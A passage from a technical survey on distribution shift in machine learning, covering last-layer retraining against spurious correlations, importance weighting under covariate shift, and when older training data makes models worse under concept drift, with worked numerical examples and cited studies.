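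The Waterbirds results are weaker evidence about learning than they appear, because the networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, reports that an ImageNet network which had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer. Without ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues got 6.9% from ordinary training and 53.9% after retraining. Their retraining worked better on CelebA, a much larger set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to identify blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. It raised worst-group accuracy there from 39.8% to 85.0%, also without ImageNet.

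Izmailov and colleagues then tested whether training methods designed to resist spurious features learn better representations than ERM. One such method, group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO initially reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, against 68.8% for ERM. After the last layer of each network was retrained, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90%. On all six of their datasets, none of the special methods beat ERM by more than one or two percentage points after retraining, so their advantage had come mostly from a better last layer. Using a stronger network or better pretraining improved the features more than these methods did.

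### Where retraining falls short

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that the outcome depends on how noisy the two features are. In their linear model, the label differs from what the stable feature predicts by noise of variance η_c², and the spurious feature differs from the label by noise of variance η_s². The lowest training loss gives the stable feature a share

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

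of the total weight. If the standard deviation of the spurious noise is half that of the stable noise, α is only 0.2. The network's few internal features are blends of the two inputs, so a new last layer that scales the stable part back up also amplifies the spurious part, which is pure noise once the correlation has gone. When the stable feature is the less noisy one, the eventual error after retraining is at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the lowest possible. When it is the noisier one, the error can be many times the lowest possible.

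Their experiments support this. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and compared the accuracy of a new last layer before and after ordinary training on the skewed data. On dominoes with various amounts of label noise, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 6.7 percentage points to a loss of 12. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images broke the background pattern, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the bird labels were clean and reduced it by 5.5 points when 10% of them were flipped. A hairstyle or phrase that was almost universal in an old period could be such a low-noise cue, and training on it could weaken features the network already had.

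To limit the damage, Ye and colleagues select some of the pretrained network's image features without using the labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, this method reached 92.4% accuracy in the worst group after retraining, compared with 87.6% for ERM.

When one unit in the network responds to both features, retraining the last layer cannot keep one response and remove the other, because that layer has a single weight for each unit. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Almost half of the benign training images included a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but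 some of the units it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch also fell, from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues suspect that retraining leaves some spurious features in use, but the change in class proportions could also explain the drop. Malignant cases made up about 12% of the training images and half of the 240 images available for retraining and tuning. A last layer fitted to the second set will predict "malignant" more often, whether or not it still relies on patches. The images of mixed units are more direct evidence that spurious features remain in use, although the researchers acknowledge that such activation maps may be inaccurate.

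More recent work still tries to improve the representation. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds using a method meant to diversify the features they learn. The middle layers of early-round networks gave substantially less information about the CIFAR part of the input than those of later-round networks, which supports the view that ordinary training can leave useful information unlearned. In tests on language models, however, none of the attempts to diversify features clearly beat a plain combination of independently trained models.

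The evidence suggests that the network learns the stable feature but gives it too little weight when the feature is reliable and a few percent of the training examples are exceptions to the old pattern. The network is more likely to miss the feature, or blend it badly with others, when the training data contain no exceptions, the feature is noisy, or there is too little data to learn it.

### Retraining the last layer on recent data

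Nearly all of these experiments define the spurious correlation by group, such as background, colour or gender, rather than by date, so applying their results to old data is an inference. The inference is reasonable where an old cue has weakened and recent examples provide the exceptions. But many features usually change at once over time, and a recent sample is not a balanced set of groups.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested a dataset split by time, with satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. The training images were from before 2016, and later ones were used for retraining and testing. Retraining the last layer improved the best group DRO models on this dataset but not on their others. They attribute the improvement to the new last layer adapting to the later images. Their best network still reached only 50.6% accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, above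 the previous record of 47.6%.

A new last layer fitted to recent data can correct the weight of any feature the network already computes. It can reduce the weight of curled hair if that no longer indicates a girl in a school portrait, and it can reverse the sign of a feature that now predicts the opposite label. The recent examples must be labelled, and the network should not have trained on them before, because features can look more reliable on familiar data than they are. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% accuracy in the worst group when they retrained the last layer on held-out images, and 80.7% when they reused training images.

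The recent data also need enough exceptions to the old pattern. If curled hair still identified girls in 90% of the new portraits, the new layer would probably still use it. That would not hurt accuracy on similar portraits, but the model could make more errors if the fashion faded further. A last layer fitted to recent data will also usually do worse on older data, as the drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds suggests.

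Retraining the last layer cannot supply a feature that the earlier layers do not compute, or separate old and new cues that the network has blended into one unit. A network trained only on a period when the old cue never failed has the first problem, as do the networks trained on dominoes without exceptions. Fixing either problem requires changing the earlier layers, which takes far more data. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 35.6% when they retrained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, and 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. A small recent sample may thus be enough to reweight features learned from a large older dataset, but not to replace that dataset.

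## When does a change in the inputs alone cause errors?

Under covariate shift, the labels on old examples remain correct. Whether the shift causes errors depends mainly on the model class. If the class contains the true relation between inputs and labels, a single model can fit both old and new inputs. Otherwise, every model in the class makes errors somewhere, and ERM tends to select one whose errors fall where training inputs are rare.

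### If the model class contains the true relation

Suppose some parameter setting θ* gives the true probability of every answer for every input. *Lecture 3*, a set of university slides (Tian, 2024), contains a short proof that θ* then minimises the expected log loss under any distribution of inputs. At a single input x, the expected loss of another setting θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the one θ predicts, which is never negative. θ* is therefore the best choice at every x, and a change in P(X) alters only how much each x counts in the average.

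With enough old data, maximum likelihood therefore finds θ*, provided the old inputs vary enough to distinguish it from the alternatives. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how much is enough. Their bound on the excess risk, the expected loss in deployment above that of θ*, is

excess risk ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

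Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of parameters and c a constant, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. S stands for the source (the training inputs) and T for the target (the deployment inputs). I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the expected loss curves around θ* under each distribution of inputs. I_S⁻¹/n is roughly the variance of the fitted parameters, so it is large in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. I_T measures how much an error in each direction increases the deployment loss. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it adds up these increases. Without a shift, the product of I_S⁻¹ and I_T is the identity matrix and its trace is d.

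For example, let the answers be y = x² plus random noise of variance 1. Nine-tenths of the training inputs are old and uniform on [0, 1]. The rest are recent and uniform on [1, 2], where the model will be used. A model of the form a + bx + cx² can represent the true relation, and for large n its expected squared error, beyond the noise itself, is about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. This is 10.7/n for the mixed training set, compared with 3/n if all n inputs had come from [1, 2]. Training on the recent tenth alone would give 30/n, so discarding the old examples nearly triples the error, even though they are less useful than recent ones.

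Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method trained on the same examples can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Neither bound requires a limit on how much more common an input may become. In linear regression with 10 independent standard normal inputs, shifting their mean by a distance of 10 raises the trace from 10 to 110. The model needs about eleven times as many examples for the same accuracy, but it still converges to the right answer.

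Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. Even if they are, the theorem also requires a loss with a single minimum and an invertible I_S, and a network with more parameters than examples normally has neither. Ge and colleagues also cite a result by Ma and colleagues that an unweighted fit can be suboptimal for flexible kernel models even when the model class contains the truth.

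### When the model has to compromise

We now fit a straight line to the same inputs, leaving out the noise. No line matches y = x² everywhere, so the best line depends on how the inputs are weighted. The table compares the ERM line with the best line for deployment inputs.

| Fit | Line | Prediction at x = 2 (true value 4) | Mean squared error on [1, 2] | Mean squared error on the training mixture |
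|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | 1.62x − 0.44 | 2.79 | 0.285 | 0.063 |
| Importance weighting | 3x − 13/6 | 3.83 | 0.0056 | 1.21 |

At x = 2 the ERM line is off by 1.21 and the weighted line by 0.17. Over the whole deployment range, the ERM line's mean squared error is about fifty times the weighted line's. More data in the same proportions would not fix this, because 1.62x − 0.44 is the line ERM would fit with infinite data. On a random test split, the ERM line would have the lower error by a factor of 19.

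Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of the two input densities:

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

The average weighted loss under the training distribution then equals the ordinary average loss in deployment. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the one-line derivation. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both periods, so multiplying p_train(x) P(y|x) by w(x) gives p_deploy(x) P(y|x). In the example, the weight is 1/0.1 = 10 on [1, 2] and 0 on [0, 1].

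*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proved that with unlimited data this ratio is the optimal weight for a misspecified model, while equal weights are optimal for a well-specified one. Both results hold for the parabola. If the model includes the x² term, weighting gives an error of 30/n instead of 10.7/n, because it discards the old examples for no benefit.

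Even a flexible model can make errors when only the inputs change, because the functions it can fit may not include the true relation. A class of smooth functions, for instance, cannot exactly match a relation with a sudden jump. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, a method that covers both linear models and very flexible ones. It shows that the fit converges to the best available approximation under the weights used in training. With equal weights, this is the best approximation for the training inputs, but not necessarily for the new ones. Greater capacity usually improves the approximation everywhere, which leaves less for the weights to correct.

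### What weighting costs

The weighted line uses only a tenth of the data, which makes it more sensitive to noise. If the noise in the answers has a standard deviation of 2, the plain line has the lower expected error up to roughly 200 training examples, 20 of them recent, because its bias adds less error than the weighted line's extra variance from fitting so few points. Beyond that size, the weighted line is better. Shimodaira likewise found that the best weights at moderate sample sizes lie between equal weights and the full ratio, and proposed choosing them with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss.

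One such compromise raises the density ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. Suppose that a tenth of deployment inputs still fall in [0, 1], so that the ratio is 9 for recent inputs and 1/9 for old ones. A recent example then counts 81 times as much as an old one under the full ratio, and 9 times as much at λ = ½. The effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 12% of the actual size with the full weights and 36% with their square roots. However, the fit with square-root weights still leans towards the old inputs. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single power ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is needed.

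Kimura and Hino describe another option, which replaces the denominator of the ratio with a mixture of the two densities. If the deployment density has share λ in that mixture, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

The ratio is usually unknown. Estimating it requires a sample of recent inputs but not their labels, which is an advantage over retraining a network's last layer on recent labelled data. However, Kimura and Hino note that the estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy, telescoping density ratio estimation, builds a chain of intermediate datasets, estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results. Dated archives might already contain these intermediate datasets, one for each year.

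Raw inputs also contain many differences that are irrelevant to the answer. Two portraits might differ only in film grain, yet one could get a much larger weight because its grain is typical of recent photographs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the weights from a representation that keeps the information relevant to the answer. Examples with the same representation then share an average weight, which reduces the variance. The paper proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data, this gives a lower expected deployment risk than weighting on the raw inputs. The guarantee depends on the representation keeping the relevant information.

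### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

A line must trade errors on some examples against errors on others, but a large network can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with weights between the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the two. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. (Each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine runs, which would raise agreement somewhat.)

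The explanation lies in the log loss. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. For an example with a large margin m, the amount by which the output favours the right answer, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by log w. Even for w = 256 that is only 5.5, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. In a linear model, the boundary between the classes approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin, whatever the weights. Repeating a training example 256 times would not move that boundary either.

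Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear models on separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without error. They also show that convergence is slow. The remaining distance shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, and the weights affect its size throughout. If a linear model cannot separate the data, the weights continue to affect the solution however long training lasts.

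Practical training often ends well before the example weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, a task that typically takes three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, also preserved some of the weights' effect because it stops the outputs from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. But *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves for a broad class of weighting methods, in linear models and very wide networks, that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower average training performance significantly.

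Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the exponential tail of the loss rather than the size of the network. They replace it with a loss that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. Weights then change the ratio between margins, and this effect lasts as the margins grow. In their theoretical setting, the examples point in nearly perpendicular directions, so minimising Σ wᵢ/mᵢ for parameters of fixed size makes each margin mᵢ proportional to the cube root of its weight wᵢ. A class with a tenth as many examples therefore needs a weight of about 1,000 rather than the density ratio of 10.

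Wang and colleagues tested this on cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1, and on a small part of the CelebA photographs. They trained every network past the point where it fit all the training examples. With weights, the new loss gave test accuracy up to nine percentage points higher than the log loss did. Early stopping also made weights more effective with either loss, and on CelebA it removed most of the difference between the two losses. The evidence supports their account of the cause, but a developer who uses the log loss and stops early may lose little accuracy.

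Discarding examples can change a model's predictions in cases where weighting them does not. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of a class from the training set clearly altered the predictions, since the decision boundary depends on which examples are present. Wang and colleagues found that training with the log loss on a balanced subset was a strong baseline. For old data, this would mean removing some examples of the most common kinds of input instead of giving them small weights.

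Both sets of experiments changed the proportions of classes or groups rather than the inputs within each class, so applying their results to covariate shift is an inference. But the mechanism doesn't depend on where the weights come from. A network that fits every training example doesn't have to trade off accuracy on old examples against accuracy on recent ones. It can still be wrong on inputs that lie between the few recent examples, because reweighting doesn't add new ones.

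### Simple components tolerate larger shifts

The standard guarantee for covariate shift multiplies the training risk by the largest density ratio, which is often far too pessimistic. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, derived a better one for predictions that are the sum of two parts, f(u) + g(v), where f comes from a simpler class of functions than g. If the class contains the true relation,

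R_deploy ≤ 2 (ν_uv · R_f + ν_v · R_train)

The risks here exclude unavoidable noise. R_train is the whole model's risk in training, and R_f is the part due to errors in f. ν_uv is the largest factor by which any combination of u and v becomes more common in deployment, and ν_v is the same factor for v alone. ERM learns the simple part, f, much more accurately than the complex part, so in the new bound the larger factor, ν_uv, multiplies the small error R_f. For example, if ν_uv = 100, ν_v = 2, R_train = 0.01 and R_f = 0.0001, the standard bound is 1 and the new one is 0.06.

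The two inputs may be correlated, so errors in g would ordinarily make the estimate of f worse. The main technical result is that errors in g affect this estimate only through the square of g's error rate. The proof also assumes that g's class is rich enough to absorb any part of f that is indistinguishable from g in the training data.

Their experiments go beyond additive models. They count one feature as simpler than another if a network has a lower error on new data from the same distribution when it predicts that feature, or when it solves a similar task involving it. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushed an object, and both the object's mass and the damping of the arm's joints varied. Mass was the simpler feature, and widening its range in testing reduced the success rate less than widening the range of damping did. Experiments with satellite images and celebrity faces gave similar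 results.

On Waterbirds, too, accuracy fell less when the proportions of backgrounds changed than when the proportions of bird types did. This does not contradict the evidence that networks rely too heavily on backgrounds, because a network can lose less accuracy under the first shift than under the second and still misclassify many waterbirds on land. The bound also assumes that ERM learns something close to the true relation, which it may not do if the training data contain few exceptions to a shortcut.

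### Which shifts can be corrected?

Covariate shift does little harm when the model class can closely approximate the true relation over the whole deployment range and the old inputs vary in the same directions as the new ones. For linear regression, a developer can check the second condition before collecting any new answers, because I_S and I_T depend only on the inputs. If Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) is close to the number of parameters, old examples are about as useful as new ones.

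When the model class is too limited but the training set still includes some of every kind of deployment input, the shift causes errors that can be corrected. Weighting recovers the best model in the class but reduces the effective sample size. Enlarging the class can avoid that reduction. For example, adding an x² term to the line removes the bias and lets the old examples contribute again. Weighting by age is a poor substitute here because it gives less weight to old examples even when their inputs are still common.

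Without overlap, neither approach is reliable. If deployment includes inputs that never occur in training, p_train(x) is zero there and the importance weight is undefined. Suppose all the training inputs in the parabola example lie in [0, 1]. The fitted line is x − 1/6, which predicts 1.83 at x = 2, and the developer cannot learn what happens beyond 1 by reweighting those examples. The true relation could be x² throughout, or it could follow x² up to 1 and continue as the straight line 2x − 1. These curves are identical on the training range, but at x = 2 the first gives 4 and the second gives 3.

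A developer who knows that the relation is quadratic can still extrapolate, but the trace is 255 instead of 3, so the model needs 85 times as many examples as it would with training inputs from [1, 2]. Without that knowledge, the developer can learn the relation in the new range only from answers collected there.

All of these corrections also assume that the answers for given inputs have not changed. In the earlier example of a symptom whose meaning changed, every importance weight is 1 because the symptom is as common as before, so weighting leaves the prediction at 0.83.

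## Can more data from the past make a model worse on the present?

More old data can make a model worse on the present if the relation between inputs and answers has changed. Old examples reduce the random error in a fitted model, but they also bias it towards the old relation, and this bias can outweigh the reduction in random error. The result depends on whether the training set also contains recent examples.

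### Adding old data to a fixed recent sample

The simplest version of the problem is estimating an average. Suppose a developer has n recent measurements with variance s² and adds m old ones with the same variance, whose true mean differs from the current one by d. The average of all n + m measurements has an expected squared error of

s²/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² d²

The first term is the variance, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the squared bias. Old points make up m/(n + m) of the sample, so they move the average by that fraction of d. The table uses s² = 1, n = 100 and d = 0.12, so the offset is about an eighth of the standard deviation.

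| Old points added | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0016 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0036 | 0.0086 |
| 900 | 0.0010 | 0.0117 | 0.0127 |

The error is lowest with about 53 old points, and with more than 227 it is higher than with none. In general, including old points gives a lower error than leaving them out as long as their share of the sample is below s²/(nd²), and the best share is half of that. If d is smaller than s/√n, which is 0.1 here, no amount of old data makes the estimate worse than one from the recent sample alone.

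Old data also become less useful as recent data accumulate. With 1,000 recent points instead of 100, the break-even number of old points falls from 227 to 75, because the average of the recent points is already precise.

Economists have long known about this trade-off. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that after a sudden change in a regression relation, the best forecasts may still use some data from before the change. When the relation drifts gradually, each past year differs from the present by its own amount, and the developer has to decide how far back the training data should go.

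The harm in the example comes from giving every point the same weight. A developer who knows s, d and the age of each point can average the old and recent points separately, then combine the two averages in the best proportion. The error is then 0.0071 with 100 old points and 0.0061 with 900, and adding old points never raises it. But even unlimited old points would only lower it to 0.0059, because they provide no more information than s²/d², or about 69, recent points.

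In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) prove a similar limit for maximum likelihood. If the distribution has changed, even an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a finite amount of current data, so a large old dataset loses a greater fraction of its value than a small one. In the example, 100 old points on their own are worth 41 recent ones, and 900 are worth 64.

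Valavi and colleagues measured how text loses value with age in practice by training a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Reddit posts from separate periods. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was as useful as 50 MB of current text for predicting the next word. They also argue that including older data can lower accuracy, but the Reddit experiment doesn't test this directly because each training set came from a single period.

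### The same pattern in classifiers

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that adding shifted examples to a fixed target sample can first lower and then raise a classifier's error. Their simplest classifier has one input and puts its threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. If the added examples are all shifted by the same amount, the squared error of the threshold follows the formula above. Given 100 target examples, a shift of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 10 within each class, the classifier did best with 28 shifted examples.

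Neural networks behaved similarly on several image datasets. One task was to tell birds from cats, with rotated pictures as the extra data. Adding more slightly rotated pictures kept lowering the error. With rotations of 60° or 135°, the error was higher with twenty rotated pictures per upright one than with a smaller number. Rotation doesn't change whether a picture shows a cat, so covariate shift alone raised the error here.

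Not every shift had this effect. When the target was CIFAR-10 and the extra images came from ImageNet, adding more always helped, though less than extra CIFAR-10 images would have. In other tests, the initial benefit shrank or disappeared when the target sample was larger, which fits the example of the average.

De Silva and colleagues also looked for ways to prevent the harm. Pretraining and data augmentation (here, randomly cropping and flipping the pictures) lowered the error overall, but it still rose as shifted examples were added. It also rose when they tuned the training settings on target examples alone. They prevented the rise by weighting the average losses on target and shifted examples, as Chen and Feng do, and searching for the best weight. The best weight on the target examples was close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the shifted examples were always of some use.

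To use this remedy, a developer needs to know which examples are shifted and have some target examples left over to choose the weight. De Silva and colleagues consider the first condition hard to meet in general. Dated records make it easier, since the developer can at least separate old examples from recent ones.

If the relation between inputs and outputs has stayed the same, old data can be more useful than one would expect from the number of examples. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies regression with two datasets, a target and an auxiliary one, that share true coefficients but have different inputs. Under some conditions, the error of a model trained on the mixture falls at a faster rate than with either dataset alone. This can happen because the auxiliary inputs vary more in directions in which the target inputs barely vary, so they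 reveal coefficients that would take many target examples to estimate. The gain depends on how the inputs vary and on the relative sizes of the datasets. The paper also reports a similar advantage for language models trained on suitable mixtures.

### When all the training data are old

Without recent examples, more data can only teach the model the old relation more precisely. Whether that helps depends on how much of the relation has survived. Nguyen and colleagues worked this out for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Given N old examples, it chooses the coefficients b that minimise

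(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b · xᵢ)² + λ‖b‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The old answers are β_old · x plus noise, while the present ones follow β_new. Assume for now that the features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Two numbers then describe the change:

κ = ‖β_new‖ / ‖β_old‖, and cos θ, where θ is the angle between β_old and β_new

The scale κ falls below 1 if the features have become less predictive overall. The alignment cos θ falls below 1 if the features' relative importance has changed, or if some now have the opposite effect. The risk is the expected squared error on present cases, excluding noise, and it equals the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and β_new.

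With no data, the penalty sets every coefficient to zero and the model always predicts zero. Its risk is

‖β_new‖² = κ²‖β_old‖²

With unlimited data, the model learns β_old exactly, and its risk is

‖β_old − β_new‖² = (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β_old‖²

Subtracting the first risk from the second leaves (1 − 2κ cos θ)‖β_old‖². Unlimited old data are therefore worse than no data if κ cos θ < 1/2, which means that the present coefficients are closer to zero than to the old coefficients.

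For the sizes in between, Nguyen and colleagues choose the λ that gives the lowest risk on the old distribution. Their formula, which is exact when the number of examples and the number of features are both very large, then simplifies to

risk / ‖β_old‖² = κ² + c(1 − 2κ cos θ)

Here c is the fraction of the predictable variation in old answers that the model captures on old data it was not trained on. It rises from 0 to 1 as N grows. The risk on present cases is linear in c, so below the threshold every increase in old data makes the model better on the past but worse on the present. Noise slows the rise of c but does not move the threshold.

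The next table gives the risk relative to ‖β_old‖² when only the direction of the coefficients has changed (κ = 1), assuming that the signal and the noise have equal variance in the old data.

| Angle θ | cos θ | No data | As many examples as features | Ten times as many | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
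| 75° | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.48 |

At 60°, the amount of old data makes no difference. At 75°, a model with unlimited old data has a 48% higher risk than one that always predicts zero.

If every effect shrinks in the same proportion, old data become harmful once the effects are less than half their former size. If some features stop being predictive while the rest are unchanged, κ cos θ equals the share of the old signal carried by the surviving features, so old data become harmful once that share falls below a half. If features switch sign instead, old data become harmful sooner, once the switched features account for more than a quarter of the old signal.

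### When features differ in strength

In real data, some features vary much more than others, and a model needs fewer examples to learn the effects of the more variable ones. Nguyen and colleagues studied two equally large groups of features that carry equal shares of the signal, where one group has ten times the variance of the other. In this setting, the risk no longer has to move in one direction as data accumulate.

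Suppose one group of features loses all its predictive value and the other is unchanged. The risk is then half of the original signal variance with either no old data or unlimited old data. If the low-variance features changed, a moderate amount of old data lowers the risk, because the model mainly learns the high-variance features, which are still predictive. More old data then raises the risk as the model learns the outdated effects of the low-variance features. If the high-variance features changed, the risk rises first and falls only when the model has enough data to learn the low-variance features.

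A trial on a small old dataset can therefore mislead. The old data may look safe when more of them would harm the model, or useless when more would help.

### Tests on transformers and image classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each input was a list of example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from one linear function, followed by a new x whose y the network had to predict. They trained an eight-layer network on about a million such functions, each with 32 features. A network trained this way can estimate a new function from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Earlier research suggests its predictions resemble those of well-tuned ridge regression.

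For the test, they sampled 10,000 new functions and changed each function's coefficients after the example pairs and before the final question, so the pairs acted as old data and a longer list contained more of it. The errors closely matched the theory. Longer lists reduced the error when the change was small and increased it when the change was large.

When the features had unequal variances, the result depended on the network's earlier training. Networks trained on functions with equal-variance features showed a more pronounced temporary rise in error than the theory predicts for ordinary ridge regression. Networks trained on functions with unequal-variance features behaved as if they applied a separate penalty to each group of features, which in effect evened out the variances and averaged the change over both groups.

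The other tests used MNIST's handwritten digits and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Nguyen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on up to 60,000 images. They split each test image into principal components, patterns of pixels ordered by how much they vary between images. They left the high-variance components alone and shuffled the others among the test images, so that the shuffled components kept their usual range of values but no longer indicated the label. When they left only a few components unshuffled, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

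These results extend the theory to classification, but only qualitatively. Shuffling also produces combinations of components that real images may never contain, so it changed the inputs as well as the relation.

### What the threshold depends on

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that the developer tunes the penalty on old data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that if the developer instead uses the best penalty for the deployment distribution, more training data never raise the risk of ridge regression, no matter how the inputs or their relation to the outputs have changed. Both this result and the threshold hold for large numbers of examples and features. In experiments with 25 to 200 MNIST training images and several degrees of shift, the error of the best-tuned model also fell as the training set grew.

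At 75° with unlimited old data, a penalty λ of about 2.9 would shrink the coefficients to roughly a quarter of their old values and reduce the risk from 1.48 to 0.93, slightly better than predicting zero. So the old data still contain some useful information, and the harm comes from relying on them as heavily as their fit to the past would justify. But Patil and colleagues assume that the best penalty is known. A developer with only old data cannot find it, and one with labelled recent examples could also use them for training.

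The result also depends on using zero as the comparison. If the answers are measured from their average, predicting zero means predicting the average for everyone. A developer may have a better fallback, such as an earlier model. If the penalty pulled the coefficients towards that model's instead of zero, the same algebra would apply to differences from the earlier model's coefficients, and old data would be harmful if the present coefficients were closer to those than to β_old.

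Finally, Nguyen and colleagues constructed every change in their tests, so the results do not show how often real relations change enough to cross the threshold. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, describe one way it could happen without any change in cause and effect. Suppose that economic conditions affect both a firm's advertising and its sales, but the data do not record them. Write sales as Y = bX + gE + noise and advertising as X = E + W, where E is the state of the economy and W is other variation in advertising. The best coefficient for predicting sales from advertising is

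b + g · Var(E) / (Var(E) + Var(W))

With b = 0.2, g = 1 and Var(W) = 1, the coefficient is 1.0 when Var(E) = 4 and 0.4 when Var(E) = 0.25. A less variable economy alone would give κ = 0.4, which is below the threshold, even though the effect of advertising is still 0.2. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues note that importance weighting can't correct such a shift.

### How this differs from double descent

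More data can also make a model worse when the distribution has not changed. In double descent, the test error falls as training examples are added, rises to a peak when the model can only just fit them all, and then falls again. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with linear regression on 500 features. Without a penalty, the error peaks at around 500 examples, where the model has just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly. With the best penalty, the peak disappears. The paper proves that, with this penalty, more data from the same distribution never raise the expected error if the features are uncorrelated and normal with equal variance and the relation is truly linear. It also gives a counterexample with a different distribution and uneven noise.

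Nguyen and colleagues use such a penalty, which rules out double descent as the cause of their result. The two effects also differ in that more data improves a model once it is past the double descent peak, but keeps making a model below the threshold worse.

Both effects can occur together in models that fit their training data exactly. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studies linear models with more features than examples, fitted with the smallest coefficients that match every training point. With 600 uncorrelated features, 100 recent examples and 300 old ones, fitting the recent examples alone adds an error of 0.2 times the noise variance, while fitting all 400 adds 2 times that variance. Pooling therefore makes the model worse if the signal-to-noise ratio, here ‖β_new‖² divided by the noise variance, is 3.6 or less,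 even when the old and new relations are identical.

With a stronger signal, whether pooling helps depends on the size of the change. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, pooling helps as long as ‖β_old − β_new‖² is less than 43% of ‖β_new‖². If that difference is 67% or more, pooling does harm at any signal-to-noise ratio.

An improvement after deleting data does not prove that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) shows that removing random training points can improve ridge regression under certain penalties, but that in large samples the improvement requires a difference between the training and test distributions.

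A developer with some labelled recent examples can distinguish double descent from a change in the relation between inputs and labels by holding out both recent and old examples. In double descent, adding old data raises the error on both held-out sets. If the relation has changed, adding old data raises the error on the recent set while the error on the old set keeps falling.

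## How far back should a training set reach?

When data drift gradually, each extra year of old examples reduces sampling error but makes the training set less like the present. How far back the training set should reach depends on how fast the data drift and how many examples each year provides.

### A bound for gradual drift

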